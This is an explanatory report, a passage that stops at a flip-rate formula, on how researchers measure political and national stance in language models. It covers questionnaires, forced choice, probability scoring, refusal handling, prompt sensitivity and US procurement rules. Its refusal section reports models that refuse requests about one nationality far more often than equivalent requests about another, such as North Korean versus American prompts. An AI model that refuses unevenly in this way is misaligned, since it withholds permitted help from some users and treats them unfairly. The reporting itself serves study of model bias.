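# Measuring political and national stance in language models: wording, temperature and behaviour

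## What it means for a language model to have a political or national stance

A large language model is a program that generates text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on one. A model's stance is its tendency to favour one side of a political issue, or one party, politician or country, over another. Academics began measuring the stance of chatbots soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and journalists, companies and governments now do it too. Stance is hard to measure with a quiz because a model may give one answer to a direct question but favour a different side when a user asks it for a speech, and a small change to the question can affect the score.

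### Where an answer comes from

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software then draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the more likely tokens. The starting text, called the prompt, contains the user's question and any instructions that the company has put in front of it. An answer to a political question is therefore one draw from many possible answers. If a model gives a 70% probability to "disagree" and 30% to "agree", someone who asks once has a 30% chance of seeing the less likely answer.

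Developers shape these probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues documents but answers questions poorly. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023), in *The political ideology of conversational AI*, describe how OpenAI did this for the first ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained the model on them. Trainers also ranked competing answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scores answers. It then trained the chatbot to give answers that score well. A political lean could enter through the web text, the trainers' judgments or the company's content filters, and Hartmann and colleagues left open which mattered most.

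### One tax, two requests

The Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, includes the statement "The rich are too highly taxed." A chatbot asked whether it agrees may say yes, say no, or reply that it is an AI and has no opinions. Whatever it replies is its stated answer.

Behaviour is what a model does in a task that does not ask for its opinion. For example, if a user asks a chatbot for an op-ed on taxing the rich, the piece may argue for or against higher taxes, and it may give the other side half the space or a single dismissive line. Classifying posts, giving advice, writing code and refusing a request also count as behaviour.

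A model's stated position may not match what it writes. A model that declines to take a side on the tax might still argue for raising it in nine out of ten op-eds. Another might disagree with the statement when pressed, but write equally good articles for whichever side the user names.

### Defaults, imitation and equal service

People who ask whether a model is biased may be asking any of three questions. The first is what position the model takes by default, when no one has asked it to play a role. The second is what positions it can imitate. The third is whether it serves users of different politics or nationalities equally well.

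Imitation is the easiest to demonstrate. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven models take the Political Compass Test while playing 200,000 invented people, each with a short written description. The smallest models' scores covered 14 to 35% of the test's political space, and the largest models' covered up to 49%. When the descriptions also included an explicit right-wing, authoritarian label, every model's scores moved in that direction. So a model can write the tax op-ed from a socialist or free-market position on request, but this is little evidence of what it writes when the request names no side.

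A model with a perfectly central default could still fail to serve users equally. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit with 160 American ChatGPT users just before the 2026 midterm elections. Each participant put the same questions to their own account, twice with the chatbot's memory of past conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the slant of the answers on a seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. The shift is small and the numbers are preliminary, but an audit using a blank account would have missed it. The judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) also tests whether ChatGPT's answers vary with the politics it could infer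 about a user.

Measuring a model's stance means answering the questions about defaults and equal service. Imitation is mostly a source of error, because a tester who accidentally hints at the expected politics may end up measuring the model's response to the hint.

### The usual instruments

Most tests use questions written for people. The Political Compass Test, for example, has 62 statements on topics such as the economy, personal values, religion and sex. Respondents choose between "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places each respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from -10 to +10.

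Voting-advice questionnaires compare a person's answers with the positions of actual parties. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which voters used more than 21 million times during the 2021 federal election campaign, has 38 statements and returns a percentage match with each party. The Dutch StemWijzer works similarly. Their scores are easier to interpret than a position on a political compass, but only within one country and one election.

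Researchers compare models with the public by asking them questions from opinion polls, such as Pew surveys or the World Values Survey, and checking whose answers the model's resemble. Santurkar and colleagues did this with American polls in 2023. According to the summary in *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (2023), the models leaned toward the liberal attitudes of more educated and wealthier people.

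To measure national stance, testers can use the questions international pollsters ask people, such as whether they view China or the United States favourably or unfavourably. They can also compare what models write about different countries' leaders. These measures can seem to conflict. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* cites earlier work in which models working in English tended to prefer democratic leaders to authoritarian ones, while Euronews' *AI more critical of Western leaders than autocrats, study finds* (2026) reports what sounds like the opposite. Both findings could be true, since a model might rate an elected leader highly and still produce more criticism of that leader because its training text contains more of it.

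### The early finding: left and libertarian

The common belief that chatbots lean left rests heavily on a few studies from 2023 and early 2024. Hartmann and colleagues gave ChatGPT the German, Dutch and Political Compass questionnaires, a total of 630 statements counting reworded repeats. Its answers to the German questions had a 72.4% match with the Greens and a 38.2% match with the party that the researchers label Nationalists. The Greens, who had won 14.8% of the vote, came first or tied for first in every variation the researchers tried, including reversed order, negated statements and translation. The Political Compass Test also placed ChatGPT on the libertarian left, and ChatGPT disagreed that the rich are too highly taxed.

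In *More human than human*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) asked the same questions 100 times, shuffling the order each time, to deal with the randomness of the answers. They reported a systematic lean toward the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and Labour in the United Kingdom.

Both of those studies looked only at ChatGPT. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models, running each test ten times per model. On the Political Compass Test, the models averaged -3.69 on the economic axis and -4.19 on the social axis, which is moderately left and libertarian. Most of the other tests gave similar results, but the Nolan Test classed most of the same models as centrists.

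Rozado also tested five base models, which scored near the centre. These scores don't establish that post-training causes the lean, because on average 42% of the base models' replies contained no usable answer, and Rozado's own reading of a sample agreed with the automatic scoring only 56% of the time. Incoherent answers tend to average out to the centre whatever the model absorbed in pretraining. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found the same central scores for base models and raised the same doubt. Rozado has much better evidence that post-training can move a model, since a modest amount of politically slanted training text was enough to steer one to a chosen part of the spectrum.

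These findings are about models that companies have long since replaced. Later results are more mixed. *Large Means Left* (2025) still found a lean toward left-leaning parties on the Wahl-O-Mat, while Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that most models' texts were near the middle of Swedish politics, with Grok the exception.

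### Who measures stance now

Journalists use these tests to inform readers and voters. In the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked several models political questions written by academics. ChatGPT's model gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) covers a study of voting recommendations in which Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference.

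In the United States, measurements of a model's political stance can also affect government contracts. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

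The White House budget office turned this into instructions for agencies in its director's December 2025 memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Every new contract for a language model must include terms on both principles, and agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vendors must supply basic documentation and a way for users to report violations. An agency that wants more can ask for the vendor's own bias evaluations and the method behind them, such as testing pairs of prompts on political topics. The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

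Agencies have carried this out in different ways. The Department of Energy (2026) sent its buyers a letter on the principles in May. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports an October 20 memo telling military buyers that compliance is mandatory and giving them template contract language. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, put its AI clause into effect on October 19, 2026 as an interim policy, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the final text drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and nearly all mention of "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" toward factual, objective answers.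 But the government keeps the right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, and three other organisations had objected to the previous draft. EPIC (2026) argued that the draft never explained how to measure objectivity or neutrality, so officials could pick whatever benchmark suited them. The GSA removed much of the wording the groups disliked, but the measurement problem remains, because the fairness of a right to test for ideological content depends on the test.

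### Is there an opinion to find?

Two concepts from survey research, reliability and validity, help in judging such a test. A test is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result when repeated under equivalent conditions, and valid to the extent that it measures what it is supposed to measure. If a chatbot disagrees with the tax statement in 99 runs out of 100, the result is reliable, but it may have little validity as a measure of how the chatbot writes about tax.

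The early studies were fairly reliable in the narrow sense that repeated tests gave similar scores. Across Rozado's ten retakes, a chat model's scores typically varied by about 7% of their average. The validity of the tests was more doubtful. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) point out that one quiz used by both Rozado and Motoki and colleagues comes from a website that also has a quiz on which Greek god you resemble. Their larger criticism is that people rarely ask chatbots survey questions, and that most studies forced the models to pick an option, which can change the answer.

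Researchers disagree about whether language models have stable views to measure. Pollsters assume that a person has an attitude and that a question brings it out more or less well. Some researchers assume the same of models and treat a forced answer as the model's true view. Röttger and colleagues reject this, and recommend claims about particular uses over general claims about a model's values. Bernardelle and colleagues also interpret a model's scores as products of the interaction rather than fixed properties of the model.

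Average scores also call for caution because they can hide opposite leanings on different topics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) scores each model by the share of its replies that judges called liberal minus the share they called conservative. A model that is always neutral scores zero, but so does one that is strongly liberal on half the topics and strongly conservative on the rest. Grok's moderate score similarly combined conservative replies on security with liberal ones on social justice.

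Röttger and colleagues read 100 replies in which models had declined to pick an option, and 95 stressed that the model could not hold an opinion. Post-training shapes these denials as much as any other answer, so they are poor evidence of what a model will write in an op-ed.

Still, scepticism can go too far, because models' answers are not pure noise. The Greens came first in all six of Hartmann and colleagues' German runs. Even in Röttger and colleagues' own experiment, rewording the question shifted two models' scores a long way but left both in the left-libertarian quadrant. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) argues from 15 Romanian bills that legislators should worry less about a stable lean than about models producing plausible but invented reasons for laws they have little information about. That may well be good advice for legislators,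 but the test scored how closely a model's reasons matched the official ones, so it is weak evidence about how much the models leaned.

A model's tendency can be real without being an opinion in the human sense. The evidence so far supports only claims that state their conditions, such as that a given model, asked in English with particular wordings and at a particular temperature, disagreed that the rich are too highly taxed in a certain number of runs out of a hundred. A tester has to check separately whether the model's op-eds lean the same way.

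## Choosing questions and turning answers into a score

To score a model's political leaning, testers must choose a questionnaire, the form answers may take, how to handle refusals, and a rule for combining the answers. Each choice can change the result, and published scores often come with few details about these choices. Röttger and colleagues reviewed the 12 studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test by February 2024 and found that eight did not report the settings used to generate the answers.

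### The questionnaire

The Political Compass Test is popular partly because it is convenient. Bernardelle and colleagues accept that it simplifies political beliefs but defend it as a consistent and manageable way to compare many models. They also point to Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on most other tests.

The test's statements are a weak point. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, object that there is little documentation of how the test's makers developed it or whom they tried it out on. Some statements have little to do with politics ("Astrology accurately explains many things"), and others use loaded wording that pushes respondents toward an answer. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Navigating the digital spectrum* that the statements have hardly changed since 2001, so some of the issues may no longer divide people,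 and newer disputes are missing. There is also no reason to think that (0, 0) is where the average voter stands in any particular country.

In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) gave four small models extra training on eight datasets, four political and four neutral, and collected 2,693 test results. Scores shifted about as often after training on neutral text as after training on political text. For example, Llama 3's social score changed significantly with all four neutral datasets, but with only three of the four political ones. Results were broadly similar on 8 Values, a comparable questionnaire. People don't change their politics after reading politically neutral text, so the researchers question whether these tests measure political bias in models at all. Extra training may change how a model handles multiple-choice questions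 in general, and this could affect its score. Either way, a modest difference in score between two versions of a chatbot is poor evidence that the developer changed its politics.

### Forcing a choice

On a test with no neutral option, a model that replies "there are good arguments on both sides" gets no score. Most testers therefore use forced choice, telling the model it must pick one of the offered options. Ten of the 12 studies in Röttger and colleagues' review did so. A model's compliance is the share of its answers that pick one of the offered options.

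In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues gave ten models all 62 statements with the four options but did not tell them to choose one. Four models, including three of the four from OpenAI, gave no valid answers, and the fourth OpenAI model gave one. Meta's Llama 2 models gave valid answers to between 6.5% and 45.2% of the statements. The two most compliant models, both from the French company Mistral, gave valid answers to 75.8% and 71.0%. Of the 100 invalid replies that the researchers read, 63 contained arguments for both sides, 22 contained arguments for one side, and only 6 were refusals.

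The researchers then added four increasingly insistent instructions. With these, both versions of GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT, gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped complying when the wording added emotional pressure, and the two GPT-4 models gave few or no valid answers whatever the instruction. The pressure needed to get a score therefore varies widely between models, and some models can't be scored at all.

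In their last experiment, Röttger and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options and asked one GPT-3.5 model and one Mistral model to write a short piece, such as a blog post, on each statement. They used ten versions of the request and still told the models to take a clear stance. GPT-4 sorted the resulting texts into agreement, disagreement or neither, and its labels matched human ones in at least 99% of a sample of 200. The majority answer changed from agreement in multiple choice to disagreement in the written text on 19 of the 62 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, and it never changed from disagreement to agreement.

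The answers changed only from agreement to disagreement, which suggests that at least part of the effect comes from the format. Models may be readier to agree when picking from a list, or readier to disagree when writing an opinion piece. Most of the changes on economic statements were toward the right and most on social statements were toward the libertarian side, but a purely political shift would probably have turned some disagreement into agreement as well.

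These models are old and their exact numbers are out of date, but format still affects results. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the model with the highest bias score on closed questions (+16.4%) had the lowest on open ones (+1.4%). Part of that drop may come from the model that graded the open answers, which sometimes labelled them "unknown" too readily.

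### Is a forced answer a default?

Röttger and colleagues object that if a model would normally decline to take a side, the side it takes under pressure is weak evidence of its normal position. Tam (2026) makes a similar point in *The Neutral Mask* about the whole literature on left-leaning models. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences, such as one about what abortion access in America should be, to the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B. On every political prompt, the model produced a balanced list of perspectives. Tam concludes that the left lean in earlier studies may come from the format, because a model that cannot answer "both" has to pick a side. This is a fair warning, but the evidence for it comes from one small model from 2024.

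Some evidence also suggests that forced answers are informative. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added an option to skip the question to several tests of social bias. This rarely changed the results by more than 5 percentage points, and when models answered rather than skipped, their preferences closely matched those in their forced answers.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and found much heavier use of neutral answers. When models could also reply "equal" or "depends", between 48.2% and 100% of their answers were neutral. Forced choice would have turned all of these into apparent preferences. The researchers then discarded the neutral answers and ranked the values using the rest. For many models, these rankings matched the same model's forced choices in concrete dilemmas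 much better. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices were left to rank.

A forced answer is therefore evidence of what a model does when it has to choose, which matters because some users and many programs demand a single label. It is weak evidence of what the model does when it doesn't have to choose. Testers can cover both cases with little extra work by asking each question with and without a neutral option and publishing the share of neutral answers. Suppose a model always disagrees that the rich are too highly taxed when it must choose, but answers "it depends" 95 times out of 100 when that option is available. Reporting only the first result would make the model seem far more opinionated than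 most users would find it.

### Reading the answer

*QSTN* (2025), which describes a software package for giving questionnaires to models, groups the methods of getting a closed answer into three types. Testers can read the probabilities of the answer tokens, restrict the model's output to the allowed options, or let the model write freely and classify the text afterwards.

The simplest approach is string matching, which searches the reply for the name or letter of an option. This works well if the reply is just "Disagree", but badly if it is a paragraph that mentions both "agree" and "disagree". Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, checked string matching against human labels on replies to American opinion questions and found it right only 55% of the time. A small language model that they trained on about 1,000 labelled replies was right 99% of the time. Testers can avoid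 the problem with software that blocks every output except the listed options, but the model then has to pick one, so they can't tell whether it would have declined to answer.

A tester can read the model's option probabilities instead of having it write a reply. The tester ends the prompt where the answer should begin, looks up the probability of each option's token ("A", "B" and so on), and rescales these to add up to one. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) calls this the standard way to survey language models and credits it to Santurkar and colleagues. This method takes one pass through the model and shows how close the options were, whereas a single written answer shows only the chosen option. But many companies don't provide these probabilities, or provide them only for the few most likely tokens.

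The rescaling can also hide a refusal. Suppose the four options together get only 3% of the probability, with 2% on "disagree", while the other 97% goes to tokens that would start a sentence such as "As an AI". After rescaling, the model appears to disagree with a probability of two thirds. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) applies the same method to a medical questionnaire and guards against this problem by recording the total probability on the options before rescaling, as a measure of compliance. Political tests could do the same.

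Even with good compliance, the most likely first token may not match the answer the model goes on to write. Wang and colleagues compared the two for six models on 414 opinion questions. The first token and written answer disagreed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused many, but not all, of the mismatches. When the prompt included a sample answer of "C" to show the format, the largest Llama 2 model's most likely first token was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread much more evenly.

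*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods from the three families, using ten models and 32 million simulated answers to political surveys. The models had to predict how particular people would answer, so the accuracy results are weak evidence of the models' own stance. The paper also tested consistency, which is more relevant here, by changing the labels and order of the options and measuring how far the answers stayed the same. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the largest models scored 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.74 with restricted choice, and 0.76 with writing first and classifying afterwards.

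Testers who let the model write its answers need a classifier to score them, and the classifier can make mistakes. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) limits this risk by keeping answers to 50 words and having three models rate each one on a five-point scale, without identifying the model that wrote it. The score is the median of the three ratings. Reading probabilities instead is still common. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reads first-token probabilities on the Political Compass Test with the options in both orders, averages the two, and submits the most likely answer to the official website.

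### Refusals

A refusal has no obvious place on a left-right scale. *Framing the Narrative* resubmits failed prompts up to five more times and excludes those that never get a usable answer, though it reports how often models refused on the first attempt. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of the 2026 Swedish election, keeps refusal as a separate category beside five grades of stance. How refusals were handled made little difference there, because models refused only 1,301 of 146,350 requests, with rates from 0.1% for Mistral to 2.9% for DeepSeek.

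Refusals are not always so rare. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), which asks models about international conflicts using pairs of prompts with different countries, full refusals ranged from none to 22.2% of responses. Whether a model refuses both prompts in a pair or only one matters more than its overall refusal rate. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-122B both fully refused a little over a fifth of the time. But when GPT-OSS-120B refused one prompt in a pair, it usually refused the other too. It refused only one in 3.8% of cases, compared with 18.0% for Qwen3.5-122B. Someone who asked Qwen about one country would quite often get an analysis that someone asking about the other would not.

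A tester who deletes refusals before scoring can miss a difference in how a model treats two nationalities. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models how they would feel about, for example, renting a room to an American or North Korean person with a mental health condition. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones, and the other two models refused none.

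Kashif and colleagues then passed the refusals to seven automatic bias detectors, and none identified the difference in refusal rates. Most of the detectors that could tell biased text from unbiased text classified polite refusals as unbiased, so including the refusals made North Koreans look better treated. The one apparent exception was a word list that contained "can" and so matched every "I can't". The detectors assess one response at a time, but detecting unequal refusal requires comparing the rates for the two groups.

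Refusals can also be miscounted. In a second set of prompts, about what action to take, the researchers' first filter missed 20 refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. Without those 20, Llama appeared to refuse North Korean prompts 1.15 times as often as American ones, and including them raised the ratio to 1.76.

Studies should report refusals as a separate result, broken down by side, alongside the stance of the remaining answers. *Clash of Languages* (2026) goes further by rating each response on a five-level compliance scale, grading hedging separately, and comparing requests to argue for a position with requests to argue against it. This would detect a model that writes a confident op-ed for higher taxes but a grudging one against them.

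### From answers to a number

Once there is an answer to every statement, the tester needs a scoring rule. In the Political Compass Test's weighted sum, each option of each statement has its own weight. If the tester has read probabilities, there is no need to pick a single answer per statement. Every option can count in proportion to its probability:

score = sum, over all statements q and options k, of p(q, k) × w(q, k)

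Here p(q, k) is the rescaled probability that the model gives option k on statement q, and w(q, k) is the weight of that option. The result is the average score the model would get if it took the test many times in the same form.

This example uses invented numbers throughout. For the statement that the rich are too highly taxed, the model gives the four answer options probabilities of 0.24, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. These add up to 0.80, so compliance on this statement is 80%. Dividing each probability by 0.80 gives the p column below.

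| Option | p | Weight | p × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 0.30 | -0.50 | -0.150 |
| Disagree | 0.40 | -0.25 | -0.100 |
| Agree | 0.20 | +0.25 | +0.050 |
| Strongly agree | 0.10 | +0.50 | +0.050 |
| Total | 1.00 | | -0.150 |

This statement moves the model's score 0.15 points to the left. Counting only the most likely answer, "disagree", would move it 0.25 points. If 18 economic statements all came out like this, the model would score -2.7 under the first rule and -4.5 under the second. Counting only the top answer makes a model that spreads its probability over several answers look as if it always gives the same one. Neither score accounts for the missing 20% of probability.

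### How the Political Compass adds up

The test's owners do not publish the weights, so Debevc and colleagues inferred them from the test's scores. They generated 372 complete sets of random answers, submitted each to the public website and recorded the two coordinates it returned. Because the score is a weighted sum, they could recover the relative weights by fitting a linear model to 322 of the sets. They tested the model on the other 50, where its typical error was about 0.003 points on a scale 20 points wide.

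They found that 18 statements count toward the economic axis and 43 toward the social axis, with no overlap. The remaining statement, which says that a genuine free market requires restrictions on monopoly-building multinationals, has no effect on the score. The researchers confirmed this on the website by trying all four answers. (An earlier reconstruction by another team counted 17 economic and 45 social statements.)

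Both axes have the same length, but the economic axis has fewer statements, so each one carries more weight. Moving from one extreme answer to the other shifts the economic score by 1.11 points on average, and the social score by 0.47. Changing an answer about tax therefore moves a model's score more than twice as far as changing an answer about religion or sex.

The heavy weights also make the economic score noisier. Debevc and colleagues calculate that random answers give a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis, or standard deviations of about 2.0 and 1.2 points. Guessing could therefore easily put a model two points left of centre in a single run. Rozado's averages cover far too many runs for guessing to explain them.

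### The false centre

Random answers average out at the centre of the compass. In the worked example, giving each option a probability of 0.25 makes the total zero, and the same happens across the whole test. A model that cannot understand the statements will therefore get an average score near (0, 0), the same as a committed moderate.

Another failure, always picking the first option on the list, can look like a political stance. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model that does this would score about (0.0, +4.36), which is clearly authoritarian. The economic score is unaffected because agreeing counts as left on half of the statements and right on the other half. On the social axis, agreeing counts in the same direction on 31 of the 43 statements, so the effects don't cancel out. Testers can correct for this by reversing the order of the options and their labels and averaging the results.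 This removes the false authoritarian score, but the model then falsely appears centrist.

To distinguish moderate models from those that were guessing, Debevc and colleagues looked at the individual answers of eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, averaged over 300 combinations of wording, language and format. For each model, they calculated the proportion of its most likely answers that leaned libertarian-left. Guessing would give 0.50, which is what the smallest Gemma model scored on both the economic and social axes. That model also chose one of the two "strongly" options on almost 80% of statements, so its central position came from strong answers that cancelled each other out. The largest Gemma model scored 0.71 on economic statements and 0.70 on social ones, so its lean was visible in its individual answers.

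When the researchers told the largest Gemma model to answer as a centrist, the share of "strongly" answers on economic statements fell from 61% to 21%, but the direction of the answers changed only slightly.

All this complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. Larger models often score further left than smaller ones, but some of that difference may arise because the larger models are better at answering the questions.

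### Letting the model write first

Debevc and colleagues got most of their results by reading answer probabilities directly. They also ran an English-only version in which the model first wrote a reply to each statement. They then added a short cue asking for the final answer and read the probabilities of the options at that point, so the model classified its own text. Where both the text and the classification gave a clear answer, they matched in 95.0% of cases, though only in 75.3% for the smallest Gemma model.

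Writing first moved the average score 0.65 points to the left and 0.72 points toward the libertarian end, but the uncertainty ranges across models included zero. When the Qwen models used their "thinking" mode, which produces reasoning before the reply, the shifts from direct scoring were larger, at 1.91 and 1.54 points. These comparisons rest on only 12 matching prompts per model. In a larger comparison within the Qwen family, thinking moved the economic score only 0.33 points to the left relative to ordinary chat, and other settings that differed between the two modes may account for part of that shift.

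Röttger and colleagues had found that free text moved economic answers mostly to the right. The two experiments used different models and requests, and Röttger and colleagues asked for opinion pieces with a clear stance. Together, the experiments give no general rule for converting a direct score into a score for written answers. A tester who cares about written answers has to collect them, which takes much more computing time. Debevc and colleagues needed about 40 hours of graphics-processor time for direct scoring in 14 languages, and about 672 hours for the chat version in English alone.

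### A questionnaire from political science

Faulborn and colleagues tried to fix several of these problems. They took statements on political issues from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades, and also used the Political Compass statements. Two of the researchers labelled each of the 89 statements as left or right and as economic or cultural. GPT-4 then wrote two more versions of each, one with the same meaning and one expressing the other side's view. Presenting every version to 11 models in ten ways, three times each, produced 88,110 answers.

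Nine of the ten ways of asking allowed a free-text answer. A classifier sorted these answers into agree, disagree, neutral and unrelated. The score for each political side is

bias toward a side = (agree - disagree) ÷ (agree + disagree + neutral)

and the overall score is the bias toward the right minus the bias toward the left, divided by two. It runs from -1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 60 out of 100 left-wing statements, disagrees with 20 and is neutral on 20. Its bias toward the left is 0.4. If it agrees with 30 right-wing statements, disagrees with 50 and is neutral on 20, its bias toward the right is -0.2, and the overall score is -0.3.

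Neutral answers count under this rule and pull the score toward zero. A model that agrees with everything also scores zero, because it agrees with both versions of each statement. This is useful because a model may agree with statements from both sides. GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass statement that people who refuse to work should not expect society's support, and with a World Values Survey statement that the government should do more to provide for everyone. If a questionnaire had included only one of these, GPT-3.5 would have appeared right-wing or left-wing on welfare, depending on which one was used.

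Faulborn and colleagues' results agreed with the early findings on the direction of the lean, but less so on its size. None of the 11 models was clearly on the right, and the assistant versions of the open models were to the left of their base versions. They scored both sets of statements by the same rule, so any gap between the two sets of results comes from the statements. The Political Compass statements made GPT-3.5 look more biased overall than the survey statements did, and exaggerated the cultural lean of several other models. The two sets ranked the models similarly, with rank correlations of 0.6 on cultural issues and 0.71 on economic ones. GPT-4 was close to the centre on both, and even the most biased models were only about halfway into the left-wing quadrant.

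The study's only closed format, a rating from 1 to 5, gave different results from the free-text questions. The direction of the difference varied across models, so there is no standard correction for this format either.

To keep the labels accurate, Faulborn and colleagues dropped every answer that the classifier was less than 90% confident about, which removed about a third of the data. If hedged answers are harder to classify, this would tend to remove the most cautious ones and overstate the lean. Base models, which again came out near the centre, lost a particularly large share of their answers and had wide margins of error.

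## Testing whether the wording changes the result

Every stance score comes from one way of asking a question, and the tester could nearly always have asked it differently. If a model's score changes a lot when the tester replaces "opinion" with "view", a single score is poor evidence about the model. Prompt sensitivity is the variation in measured stance caused by changes to the prompt that don't alter the question's meaning. Testers check for it by asking the same question in several forms and comparing the answers.

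### What a tester can change

Each part of a prompt can introduce its own error.

| What changes | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | "The rich pay too much tax" for "The rich are too highly taxed" | Dependence on particular words |
| Instruction | "What is your view?" for "What is your opinion?" | Dependence on how the tester asks |
| Direction | "The rich are not too highly taxed" | A habit of agreeing, or of saying no, whatever the statement |
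| Option order | "Strongly agree" first instead of last | A habit of picking by position |
| Answer labels | 1 to 4 instead of A to D, or "support" for "agree" | A preference for a particular letter, number or word |
| Preamble | A note that this is a political test | Caution or compliance that the introduction triggers |

Survey researchers have known for decades that people tend to agree with statements regardless of what they believe. They call this acquiescence bias, and they test for it by reversing the statement. For example, a model with a position on a tax should agree with one version of a statement about it and disagree with the reversed version. If it agrees with both, its answers show a tendency to agree rather than a position on the tax.

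These tests only work if the new wording keeps the meaning the same or reverses it exactly, which is harder than it sounds. *Framing the Narrative* deliberately used terms that one political side prefers. The models' answers moved toward the side whose terms the question used, and some models' answers changed sides. This shows how models respond to loaded language, but it isn't a paraphrase test, because a loaded term changes the meaning of the question.

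It can be hard to tell whether a rewording test has measured a model's inconsistency or its response to a slant in the wording. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the Political Compass Test in its official wording and in a paraphrased version. In English, paraphrasing moved four models' economic scores to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points. If the models were merely erratic, some would probably have moved left, so the shared direction suggests that one version has a slant the other lacks. This fits the complaint that the official statements are loaded.

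Reversing a question can also go wrong. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) reversed the question "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" by asking whether the Israelis are entitled to theirs, but someone could answer yes to both without contradiction.

### One changed phrase

Röttger and colleagues reviewed 12 Political Compass studies and found that, by February 2024, only three had tested robustness beyond repeating the same prompts. They therefore wrote ten versions of the opening question, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and the same sentence with "view" in place of "opinion". They kept the statements and options fixed and set the temperature to zero. They tested one version of GPT-3.5 and one of Mistral 7B, because these two models had complied most readily when forced to choose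 an option.

GPT-3.5 scored (-1.5, -1.9) when asked how it perceives each statement and (-3.2, -4.4) when told to state its opinion. The gap between these scores is wider than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test website's chart for the 2020 election, although the website placed the two men close together.

Individual answers changed as well. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". It gave contradictory answers of this kind on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14.

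No simple correction would fix this, because the same change in wording moved the two models in different directions. Mistral scored (-6.0, -3.5) with "perceive" and (-3.6, -5.2) with "perspective", so its result was more left-wing with "perceive", while GPT-3.5's was more left-wing with "perspective".

The result is now mostly of historical interest. Both models are long out of date, and the prompts included the line "or I will lose my job" to force a choice, which is an unusual way to ask. The published gaps are between the two most distant of ten results, so they show how far a score can move rather than how far it usually moves. But the experiment made it hard to defend reporting a compass position from a single wording.

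### Two ways to measure instability

A flip rate counts how often an answer changes sides:

flip rate = comparisons in which the answer changes sides ÷ all comparisons

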